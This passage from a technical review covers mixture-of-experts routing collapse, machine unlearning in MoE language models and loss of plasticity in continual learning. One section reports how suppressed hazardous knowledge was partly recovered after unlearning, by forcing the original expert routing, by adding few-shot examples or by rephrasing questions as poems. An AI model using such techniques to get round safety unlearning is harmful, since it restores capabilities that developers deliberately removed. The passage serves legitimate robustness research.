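Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. If four experts have logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so top-2 routing runs only the first two.

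In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) trace mixture-of-experts models to a 1991 model by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, which required a lot of computation because it ran every expert on every input. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues turned the mixture into a component that could appear at several layers of one network. Noam Shazeer and colleagues made it sparse in 2017 by running only a few experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied in *GRIP*, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token, so about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at once.

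### How experts stop learning

The router starts with random weights, so it sends more inputs to some experts than to others before any of them has learned anything. Those experts improve sooner, and the router learns to send them even more. Pavlitska and colleagues describe how this feedback can lead to expert collapse, also known as routing collapse, in which a few experts get most of the inputs and the others get almost none.

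Under top-k routing, an expert's weights get a gradient only from the tokens that the router sends to it, as Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. An expert that is never among the top k therefore gets no gradient, however close it comes to being selected. If a layer instead runs all of its experts and weights their outputs by probability, an expert with a probability of 0.0001 still learns, but its gradient is multiplied by 0.0001.

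Whether the router's logit for an unselected expert has a gradient depends on which experts the softmax covers. In the version that Gor, Dave and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Independent Optimization*, softmax covers all the experts before the router picks the top k. An unselected expert's logit still affects the denominator, so it has a gradient. But that gradient contains no information about how useful the expert would have been, because the layer never computed the expert's output. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, softmax covers only the selected experts, so an unselected expert's logit has no gradient.

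Even then, the router can select the expert again, because earlier layers keep changing the representations that reach the router, and the logits of the selected experts can fall. In this respect, an unselected expert resembles a typical dead unit.

### Why recovery slows near zero

An expert with a small probability can recover by gradient descent, but recovery may take a very long time. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out how the recovery time depends on the starting probability. Their analysis treats training as continuous, so "time" means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

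The slowdown comes from the softmax Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each probability changes when each logit changes:

J = diag(p) − p pᵀ

The derivative of an expert's probability p_i is p_i(1 − p_i) with respect to its own logit and −p_i p_k with respect to the logit of another expert k. Both derivatives have p_i as a factor, so they approach zero as p_i does. If p_i were exactly zero, it could not change, and zero would be an invariant set like those in the previous section. Finite logits never make p_i exactly zero, but they can bring it very close.

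A small probability slows its own recovery twice because the Jacobian enters the calculation twice. The Jacobian first converts gradients for the probabilities into gradients for the logits, then converts changes in the logits into changes in the probabilities.

Take two experts, and let x be the probability of the suppressed one. Let D be its advantage, meaning how much more steeply the loss falls when probability goes to this expert rather than to the other. Gradient descent raises the suppressed expert's logit at the rate D·x(1 − x) and lowers the other's at the same rate, so the gap between them changes at 2D·x(1 − x). The probability changes by x(1 − x) per unit of that gap. Multiplying the two gives

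dx/dt = 2D·x²(1 − x)²

If D is constant, the time to get from a starting probability ε to one half is

T = (1/2D) · [1/ε − 1/(1 − ε) + 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

This is about 54/D from ε = 0.01 and about 5,009/D from ε = 0.0001. With D = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, those times correspond to about 5,400 and 500,000 steps. Almost all the delay comes at the start, and raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes half of the 5,009/D.

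With more than two experts, the others can also help. Xu, Deng and Zeng show that

dx/dt = x(1 − x)² · Γ, where Γ = Λ + x(1 + Σ w_k²) · Δ

Here w_k is expert k's share of the probability not assigned to the suppressed expert, and Δ is the suppressed expert's advantage over the weighted average of the other experts. The new term, Λ, is the covariance between the other experts' shares and their loss gradients. It is positive when the experts with the largest shares are the ones whose shares most need to fall.

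For example, suppose a suppressed expert competes with two others that hold 80% and 20% of the remaining probability. Moving probability to the more probable one raises the loss at a rate of 1, and moving it to the less probable one has no effect. Then Λ = 0.096, so the suppressed expert's probability grows by about 9.6% per unit of time, however small it is and even if the expert has no advantage of its own. This happens because the most probable expert's logit is falling, which frees some probability for the other experts. But if the gradients don't change, the growth stops once the other two experts are equally probable, and Λ then becomes negative.

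The recovery time depends on how Γ behaves between the starting probability ε and the target probability. If Γ stays between two positive constants, the time grows like ln(1/ε), so making ε a hundred times smaller adds a fixed amount to the time. If Γ shrinks in proportion to x^α, with α > 0, the time grows like 1/ε^α. The same reduction in ε then makes recovery about a hundred times slower when α = 1, as in the two-expert case, and about ten thousand times slower when α = 2.

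The delay also depends on the optimiser. If the gap between the two logits closed at a constant rate D, the suppressed expert would take 4.6/D to reach one half from 0.01, and 9.2/D from 0.0001. Adam comes closer to this constant rate than plain gradient descent does, because it rescales its steps. The power law may therefore overstate the delay for language models, which developers usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser.

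### When the experts learn too

Whether a neglected expert's probability goes to zero also depends on whether the experts can change. Suppose three experts have fixed outputs of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.5, −0.2). The best mixture is half the first and half the second, because any use of the third moves the output further from the target. If the router starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the analysis by Xu, Deng and Zeng implies that the third expert's probability tends to zero.

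If the experts' outputs can also change, the first two experts can reach the target without the third's probability falling to zero. Xu, Deng and Zeng prove this for a simple model with squared error, a single target and expert outputs that can change freely. For any positive expert learning rate, the error shrinks exponentially, so the gradients fade quickly enough to limit how far the logits can move in total. Every probability therefore settles at a value above zero, which they call an interior limit.

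An expert may not recover even if the router converges to an interior limit. If the logits travel a total distance of at most C, an expert that starts with a 25% share is guaranteed to keep only about 0.6% when C = 2, and 0.0015% when C = 5. The bound on C grows as the experts learn more slowly, so slow experts can leave the router close to collapse for a long time. Once the error is gone, no gradient remains to bring a neglected expert back.

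Xu, Deng and Zeng also tested one cause of recovery in a real network, a six-layer transformer with eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. They trained it on news text without load balancing and suppressed one expert in a layer until its average routing probability was between 0.5% and 4%. They then continued training two copies of the model on the same batches. One copy trained normally. In the other, they averaged the router gradients of the suppressed expert and its strongest competitor on one category of news, so those gradients no longer favoured either expert.

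An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, which came every 64 steps. Runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 counted as 1,024. Recovery took 796 steps on average in normal training, and removing the difference in gradients added 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58). With a cap on the number of tokens each expert could take, the average was 811 steps and the delay was 59 (interval 40 to 81). In both settings, removing the difference lowered the share of experts that recovered by 8.6 percentage points.

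Removing the gradient difference delayed recovery by only about 6–7%, so most of the recovery did not depend on it. The experiment shows that the difference helps an expert recover, but it doesn't test how recovery time grows as the starting probability shrinks. The evidence for that comes from the proofs and numerical simulations of the equations.

### Preventing and reversing collapse

The usual way to prevent collapse is to add a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use of the experts. With n experts and top-k routing, the target is for each expert to handle a share k/n of the tokens. One version, the entropy loss, is

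P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + … + P_n ln P_n

where P_i is expert i's average share of the routing over a batch. For four experts, it is −1.39 when their shares are equal and −0.17 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each, so lowering it evens out the shares. It allows the router to send each individual token to a small group of experts, as long as different tokens go to different groups.

This loss is better at preventing collapse than at reversing it, because its gradient also passes through softmax. If two experts have the same probabilities on every token, and the suppressed expert's probability is x, the entropy loss gives that expert an advantage of ln((1 − x)/x), which is 4.6 at x = 0.01 and 9.2 at x = 0.0001. The advantage doubles, but the factor x² in the probability's rate of change falls ten-thousandfold, so under plain gradient descent the probability rises about 5,000 times more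 slowly. Gor and colleagues add that balancing losses can make training unstable and that developers have to tune their strength.

Per-expert biases avoid the softmax problem. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top k. After each batch, the training code slightly raises the bias of experts that got too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that got too many. These adjustments don't come from a gradient, so they don't shrink when an expert's probability falls. If an expert is 2 points short of selection and its bias rises by 0.001 per batch, it will be selected within about 2,000 batches, provided the other scores stay the same. Once selected, it gets a gradient and can start to learn.

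Developers can also add random noise to the logits, which occasionally puts a low-ranked expert in the top k. Dividing the logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, evens out the probabilities but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 2 raises the last expert's probability from 3% to 10%, but top-2 routing still doesn't select it. Capping the number of tokens each expert can take is more direct, because the overflow can go to the underused experts.

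Reinitialisation, like the changing biases, is an outside intervention. It gives a neglected expert new weights, much as ReDo does for dormant units. The expert's routing scores have to change too, or the router will still not select it. An expert with random weights also performs poorly at first, so the router may quickly stop selecting it again. Copying a busy expert solves that problem, but the copy and the original need slightly different weights or inputs, or they will remain identical.

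Balancing doesn't always prevent collapse. Pavlitska and colleagues put mixture-of-experts layers into ResNet image classifiers and trained some of the classifiers adversarially, on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. They compared the entropy loss with the switch loss, a common alternative. With the switch loss, a layer with eight experts collapsed in both ordinary and adversarial training, and most images went to a single expert. The entropy loss kept more experts in use, especially in adversarial training.

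When Pavlitska and colleagues trained networks of five sizes adversarially with the switch loss, the collapse had an unexpected benefit. In three of the sizes, some individual experts resisted attacks better than the whole model did. The best reached about 25% accuracy on attacked images, up to 7.5 percentage points above an ordinary network. The researchers suggest that these experts improved because their training was more concentrated. Complete models were still usually more robust with the entropy loss than with the switch loss. All of these results come from small image classifiers.

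### Does suppressing one expert remove a capability?

An expert that collapses early in training has learned very little, so the model loses capacity rather than an existing capability. An expert that stops receiving inputs later in training also stops receiving gradients, so apart from any weight decay, its weights preserve what it had learned. Routing inputs away from an expert can therefore hide a capability without removing it.

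Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that ordinary unlearning methods tend to damage experts that had handled little of the material being unlearned. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge from two mixture-of-experts models, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. In one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer handled most of the tokens from this material. As unlearning continued, the router sent more of the material to other experts, which the unlearning method then damaged.

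Their most telling result came from training only the routers. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 42% to 25%, the level of random guessing, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60% to 30%. The model became nearly useless even though the experts retained everything they had learned, since their weights had not changed.

Freezing the routers does not prevent the shift. A router's choice depends on representations from earlier layers, and those change as unlearning alters the experts there. When Zhu and colleagues froze the router weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts still changed considerably, even for material the model was supposed to keep.

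Zhuang and colleagues' solution was to apply unlearning only to the expert most involved in the hazardous material, with a penalty to keep the router using that expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to chance and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 55% to 51%. MMLU accuracy fell to 47% when they applied unlearning to the top six experts in the same layer, and to 26% with six experts across different layers, so they concluded that one expert was the best choice. They also optimised 400 prompts to extract forgotten facts about other topics, but this did not raise the model's score. These tests measure only the model's answers, so they cannot rule out that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

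Two later papers found that changing one expert was not enough. Xie and colleagues argue that the knowledge is spread over several experts, so a method that changes only one has to change it drastically. They updated every expert that the hazardous material used unusually often. On Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on hazardous material was 26% after changing a single expert and 27% after changing the group, while MMLU accuracy was 49% with the single expert and 58% with the group. This is evidence that the single-expert method does more damage to other knowledge, but not that it leaves more hazardous knowledge behind.

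Part of the damage comes from routing. In methods such as gradient difference, ordinary training text protects an expert only when the router sends that text to it. If an expert handles 30% of the hazardous tokens and 1% of the ordinary ones, the forgetting objective gets a weight of 0.30 and the protection gets 0.01. Xie and colleagues gave more weight to the ordinary tokens that did reach these experts, which added one to two points of MMLU accuracy on the two models they tested. Most of the improvement over standard unlearning came from choosing the right experts.

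Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether the knowledge was still there. They took hazardous cybersecurity questions that the unlearned model routed differently from the original model, and forced the unlearned model to use the original experts. This raised accuracy from 26% to 37% after standard unlearning with RMU, and from 25% to 33% after the single-expert method.

Their own method, GRIP, restricts changes to the router so that ordinary text keeps going to the same experts, while leaving all the experts free to change. To find out which part mattered, they varied the two parts separately:

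| Control of routing | Experts updated | Accuracy regained by forcing (points) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | One | 8 | 58% |
| Soft penalty | All | 7 | 47% |
| Hard constraint | One | 7 | 60% |
| Hard constraint | All | 3 | 65% |

Updating all the experts made a clear difference only when the hard constraint kept the routing stable. With the soft penalty, updating them all mostly damaged the model, perhaps because the router could still send the material to different experts. This may explain why Zhuang and colleagues, who also used a soft penalty to control routing, found that updating one expert worked best.

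An attacker may not need access to the router. Zhu and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, or rephrased the question as a poem, and regained an average of 11.5 points after standard unlearning, 8.5 after the single-expert method and 4.5 after GRIP. The small recovery after GRIP is a good sign, but neither test involved further training, so the model might still relearn the knowledge quickly.

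## Loss of plasticity in continual learning

To test directly whether a network has become worse at learning, researchers train it on a series of new tasks, which is called continual learning, and compare how well it learns the late tasks with how well it learned the early ones. Counting dead units or idle experts is not enough, because a network can have many of them and still learn well. Over a long series of tasks, ordinary training can reduce a deep network's ability to learn until it does little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

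### Early evidence

In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied "warm starts", in which a network trains on part of a dataset and then continues on all of it. According to Liu and Mou's summary in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), starting from trained weights led to faster convergence but worse generalisation, meaning lower accuracy on examples outside the training data.

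In reinforcement learning, the data change even when the task stays the same, because the network encounters different situations as its behavior changes. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 paper that introduced the dormancy score, linked poor learning in Atari games to a growing number of dormant units. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *FIRE* that the loss of plasticity is severe when a network takes many gradient steps for each new observation.

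### The main experiments

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic demonstration. The researchers took 1,000 classes of images from the ImageNet database and made each task a choice between two classes, such as cats and houses, which allows about half a million tasks. For each task, they trained a convolutional network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. They reset the output layer between tasks and kept all the other weights.

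The tasks are equally hard on average, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. These figures are averages over 30 runs.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An 18-layer residual network started with five classes and gained five more at each of 19 further stages. At each stage it trained for 200 passes on all the classes so far. The task gets harder as classes are added, so the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped accuracy up to about 40 classes and then hurt it more and more. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. Forgetting does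 not explain the gap, because the old images stayed in the training data.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then progressively worse. When they kept the friction constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. This decline involves both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not learn another. Researchers typically stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, before the collapse appears.

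### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

A network can lose the ability to fit new training data, or it can keep fitting the data but do worse on unseen examples. Liu and Mou tested the two separately. In one test, they gave images new random labels for each task, so the network could only memorise them. On handwritten digits, the training accuracy of a four-layer network fell from 100% to the level of random guessing after 50 tasks. In the other test, they shuffled the pixels of handwritten characters differently for each task. Test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks.

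Dohare and colleagues attribute the losses in their experiments largely to a failure to fit new data, whereas the warm-start result is a failure to generalise. They leave open whether one mechanism could explain both. Tests of remedies suggest that the two failures differ at least partly. Han and colleagues found that methods that reset individual units did poorly in warm-start tests, even though such methods can preserve the ability to fit new data.

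### Dead units and growing weights

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that required less computation. They trained a network on a sequence of 800 tasks, each of which was to classify 60,000 images of handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, and the network saw each image once per task. As accuracy declined, more units died, the weights grew, and the outputs of the hidden units became less varied.

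At a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. Dohare and colleagues argue that a first-layer unit that dies in this problem stays dead forever, because pixel values are never negative. That is true if the unit's weights and bias are all negative, as in the earlier two-pixel example, but a new shuffle could revive some other units by moving bright pixels to inputs with positive weights.

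The number of dead units alone is a poor guide to loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout had about as many dead units as those trained ordinarily, but lost more plasticity. In a small regression problem, networks also lost plasticity with leaky ReLU and Swish, activation functions that prevent units from dying completely. Kong and Sutton (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, trained networks that gained one new random unit per task. The share of dead units kept rising, but accuracy stayed high, probably because the new units provided the plasticity that the dead ones no longer could.

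Growing weights can slow learning by making the loss surface curve more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose its curvature is 100 in the most curved direction and 1 in a flatter one. Gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 2/100, or 0.02, so the error in the flatter direction can shrink by at most 2% per step. If the highest curvature rises to 10,000, the limit falls to 0.02% per step. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that weights in transformers grow roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, which makes this problem more likely in long training runs.

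In the shuffled-digit experiments, every method that kept the weights small also reduced the loss of plasticity. However, networks trained with Adam lost plasticity much faster than those trained with plain gradient descent, even though their weights were about as large. Some other important factor must therefore be involved, perhaps the dead units, which made up about 60% of the network under Adam.

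### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how varied the outputs of a layer are. Put the outputs in a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit, and find its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which measure how strongly the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each by their total to get p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Suppose a layer has two units. On two examples, the first unit outputs 2 and 1, and the second outputs 1 and 2. The singular values are 3 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is about 1.75. If the first unit instead outputs 2 and 1.9, and the second outputs 1.9 and 2, the singular values are 3.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is about 1.12. The ordinary rank is 2 in both cases, but in the second case the layer provides little more than one unit would.

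A network's effective rank can fall without hurting its performance on the current task. Joudaki and colleagues argue that the feature compression that helps a network generalise also pushes it towards duplicate units. This hurts performance later, when a new task requires distinctions that the network no longer makes.

Effective rank fell along with accuracy in the shuffled-digit experiments, but this relationship did not hold under some of the remedies. Shrink-and-perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds noise, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity but left effective rank lower than in ordinary training. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026), networks trained with a penalty that kept effective rank high still lost plasticity on all four problems tested.

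### The tangent kernel and curvature

The neural tangent kernel is closer to the learning process itself. For each pair of training examples, it records how much a gradient step on one changes the network's output on the other. If this table G stays fixed and the loss is squared error, the vector of errors r changes at each step according to

r ← (I − ηG) r

where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of G is a pattern of errors that G only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. After K steps, the error along that pattern is (1 − ηλ)^K times what it was. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of the error remains when λ = 1, but about 90% remains when λ = 0.01. A network whose kernel has mostly tiny eigenvalues can therefore fit only a few kinds of change within its training budget.

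Prakash and colleagues counted the eigenvalues large enough for training to make a set amount of progress in the steps available. In a simplified network with 1,000 hidden units, this count and training accuracy fell together on images of digits with shuffled pixels. They also proved that shuffling the pixels does not change the kernel of an infinitely wide network with random weights. The damage must therefore come from what the network learned on earlier tasks.

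A related explanation uses the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. On Continual ImageNet, the Hessian at the start of task 50 had many clearly positive eigenvalues, but by task 300 most had collapsed towards zero. Prakash and colleagues call this *spectral collapse*. They show that the main part of the Hessian has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a loss-weighted version of the tangent kernel, so the two explanations largely describe the same thing.

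Remedies designed for quite different faults all prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the collapse is part of a common pathway. But saying that few directions allow fast progress nearly restates that the network learns slowly. The underlying cause still has to be found in the weights and features that earlier tasks left.

### Which measures predict future learning?

A measure that declines as a network loses its ability to learn may still be useless for predicting whether the network can learn a new task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks with high effective rank and high kernel rank can be completely unable to learn a particular task. For example, suppose a network's hidden layer responds distinctly to 98 of 100 inputs but is inactive on the other two, and its output weights are all zero, so it outputs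 zero everywhere. Its effective rank can be 98 out of a possible 100. If the new task requires outputs of 1 and −1 on the two inactive inputs and zero elsewhere, every gradient is zero and the network never improves. The rank reflects how many patterns the network can fit, but not whether the task needs those patterns.

Wang and colleagues then tested the measures on small networks trained with Adam on shuffled digits and on a slowly changing regression problem. They saved a copy every five tasks, took pairs of copies, and checked whether each measure picked the one that would cut its loss by the larger proportion on a new task. These are the results for 100 further training steps, where random choice would score 50%:

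| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |
| Effective rank | 70% | 87% |
| Tangent kernel rank | 78% | not tested |
| Hessian rank | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |

The share of active units did worse than chance on shuffled digits. This may be partly because the networks learned faster after a few tasks than they had at the start.

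Optimisation readiness is Wang and colleagues' own measure:

(‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖²)

Here g is the average gradient on the new task, L is the current loss, and E‖ĝ‖² is the average squared size of the gradient on a small batch. The first factor is large when the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second is close to 1 when the gradient varies little between batches. The measure predicts well because it uses the new task's labels, but this means that a developer needs data from the future task to calculate it, and that it comes close to measuring the first training step directly.

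*Local Redundancy* (2026) scores a network by how much it can reduce its loss on random labels. In tests on time series, choosing the pretrained checkpoint with the highest score gave better results on later tasks than choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. The score may therefore be useful when the future task is unknown.

### How the remedies work

L2 regularisation adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which produces weight decay. With it, the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks in Dohare and colleagues' version of Continual ImageNet. On shuffled digits, it only slowed the decline, and units kept dying. The walking robot needed such a strong penalty that its small weights prevented it from finding better ways to walk.

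Shrink-and-perturb multiplies all the weights by a factor below 1 and then adds random noise. The two steps work better together. The dead unit from the earlier worked example has a weight of −0.5 and a bias of −1, so its sum at x = 1 is −1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each parameter would almost never make that sum positive. Shrinking both parameters to a tenth first brings the sum to −0.15, and the same noise then reactivates the unit at x = 1 about 14% of the time. Ash and Adams used the method between rounds of training, while Dohare and colleagues applied small changes at every step. Too much noise worsened the loss of plasticity, and too little had no effect.

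Continual backpropagation resets a few units and leaves the rest to ordinary training. After each gradient step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a running score for each unit, based on the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge.
3. It adds a small fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest score.
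4. It resets that unit as ReDo does, with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and subtracts 1 from the counter.

With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the method resets about one unit every 200 steps. On the 5,000th task of Continual ImageNet, the network reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, while a newly initialized network took about 125. So it had kept its plasticity and could still benefit from earlier learning. But the score reflects only current data, so the method can erase a unit needed for an earlier task.

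FIRE changes the whole network once, before new data arrive. For each weight matrix W, it looks for the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The exact solution is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which keeps the directions in W but sets all its singular values to 1. To save computation, Han and colleagues first divide W by its overall size to get X, then repeat

X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX)

Suppose two units have incoming weights of (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2). The exact solution is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which turns two near-duplicates into completely different units. Five repetitions of the update, which Han and colleagues found sufficient in practice, reduce the ratio of the singular values from 39 to about 5, compared with 1 for the exact solution. Exact clones would stay identical because the update changes equal columns in the same way, so FIRE can enlarge a small difference between units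 but cannot create one.

Han and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. FIRE performed best on two of the three combinations of network and dataset. On the third, it came second to DASH, a reset method that uses the data to decide how far to shrink the weights. A penalty that kept the weight vectors close to perpendicular throughout training slowed learning. The networks could keep training on the old data in all these tests, so the results do not show how much knowledge would survive without it.

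No remedy works everywhere. Prakash and colleagues found that L2 regularisation failed on Continual ImageNet and that continual backpropagation failed on class-incremental CIFAR-100, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that each method worked on that same benchmark. Both groups tuned each method, so success probably depends on details of the training set-up. Combining L2 regularisation with the effective-rank penalty worked on all four of Prakash and colleagues' problems, although neither worked on all four alone.

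### Recovering plasticity after it has declined

Most of these experiments apply a remedy from the first task, so they test whether it prevents the loss of plasticity. Joudaki and colleagues tested recovery by letting a network deteriorate before they intervened. The network had to predict a number that a fixed, more complex network had calculated from a string of bits. Some of the bits changed only occasionally, one at a time, while the others were random on every example.

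The network trained with plain gradient descent for the first 2.5 million examples, during which the effective rank of its hidden layer fell and its prediction error rose. The researchers then switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million examples, and both trends reversed. The network also had fewer duplicate units after the switch, and the difference between the two phases was larger in wider networks.

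This is strong evidence that the damage was at least partly reversible without starting again. Showing full recovery would require comparing the network with a fresh one on the same new data.

### Would gradual change avoid the problem?

Random labels and shuffled pixels are extreme changes, and Liu and Mou argue that they exaggerate the loss. In their gradual version of the random-label test, the old labels blend into the new ones in small steps. With 50 steps between tasks, a network trained on handwritten digits kept nearly perfect training accuracy, whereas with abrupt changes its accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. Two steps helped only partly. A small transformer that learned a sequence of artificial ciphers showed the same pattern when the researchers gradually replaced examples of the old cipher with ones from the new.

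Their label-blending method first moves every label to an even spread over all the classes, and only then towards the new label. Halfway through, the network is learning to give the same answer for every image, so some of the benefit may come from clearing out the old labels rather than from the gradual change itself. The cipher experiment does not have this problem, so it is better evidence for their view.

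Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution as the task changes, if each change is small enough. Their proof assumes that each change only shifts and stretches the loss surface, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. This may not hold for real tasks, particularly when the new task needs features that the network has lost.

Networks can lose plasticity without abrupt change. The bit-flipping network declined even though only one slow-changing bit flipped at a time. Dohare and colleagues found similar declines on the same kind of problem with six activation functions, though their networks had only five hidden units. The CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity while its old classes stayed in the data, and the walking robot's performance collapsed under constant friction. The objection therefore applies more to the size of the effect than to its existence. The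 number of changes also matters, and Dohare and colleagues expect little loss when a model is fine-tuned only a few times. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the effect in language models over many more rounds.

### How irreversible the loss is

Loss of plasticity clearly reaches grade 1, since it persists and usually worsens as the same training process continues. Training on thousands of new tasks did not restore the networks on Continual ImageNet, so fresh data alone is not enough. These results do not establish grade 2, which requires the loss to persist under plain gradient descent whatever the data. Nobody in these studies tried to restore a damaged network using only carefully chosen or gradually changing data.

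In practice, the loss behaves like grade 3, because the demonstrated recoveries came from resetting units or changing the weights directly. It falls well short of grade 4, because continual backpropagation reversed the decline in a damaged network without discarding all its weights. Dohare and colleagues write that standard networks lose their diversity "irreversibly", but their remedies and the bit-flipping experiment support the narrower claim that ordinary training did not repair the damage, while small, continuing interventions could.

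## Loss of plasticity in language models

Developers usually pretrain a language model once on a broad mixture of text and then fine-tune it a few times, so its task changes far less often than that of an image classifier trained on thousands of tasks in sequence. But pretraining is very long, and there is evidence that small language models lose some plasticity even when the data mixture never changes. Long training can also make a model fragile, so that later updates do more damage to what it has already learned. This fragility is easy to confuse with loss of plasticity, which makes it harder for the model to learn new things.

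### The multilingual experiment

The most direct evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, who trained models on repeated cycles of eight languages and tested them on Vietnamese. They chose Vietnamese because it is unrelated to the other languages, which limits how much a model can reuse. Each cycle took 40 billion tokens, with 5 billion each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors, and the longest runs lasted 48 cycles.

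Each Vietnamese test used 5 billion tokens. The score was the area under the model's loss curve, which is smaller if the model learns faster or reaches a lower final loss. The researchers also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients before each language, so an outdated record could not have caused a decline.

At first, more training on the eight languages usually helped. The 53-million-parameter model's score improved by 0.5%, and the largest model's by more than 1.5%. Scores then got worse at every model size, starting from the second cycle for the two smallest models.

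The effect was small and often hidden by differences in which language a model had learned last. That language could change the model's Vietnamese score by about 2%, with English the most helpful. If a model's average loss on Vietnamese is 3, a 1% increase adds 0.03, so the model typically gives the correct token about 3% less probability. These models could still learn Vietnamese, unlike the image classifiers that ended up little better than a linear network.

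The decline also occurred without abrupt switches between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. The researchers did not try to reverse the loss, so the experiment establishes only grade 1, meaning that the loss persists while the same training continues.

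### Predicting when the decline starts

To estimate the onset more precisely, the researchers tested the models more often, smoothed the scores and found the point where each curve stopped improving. They then fitted a power law to the results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tasks before the decline starts, where a task is 5 billion tokens of one language.

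| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Fitted onset (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size multiplies how long it can train before it declines by about 1.8, so the onset is delayed slightly less than in proportion to size.

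One billion parameters is about three times the size of the largest model tested, and eight data points leave a lot of room for error. The usual 95% prediction interval around the fitted line runs from about 110 to 1,200 tasks, or roughly 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data do not clearly rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also tried three other formulas. Their straight-line fit gives 372 tasks for a billion parameters, while a fit to the logarithm of model size gives only 127. The power law was the best at predicting points left out of the fit.

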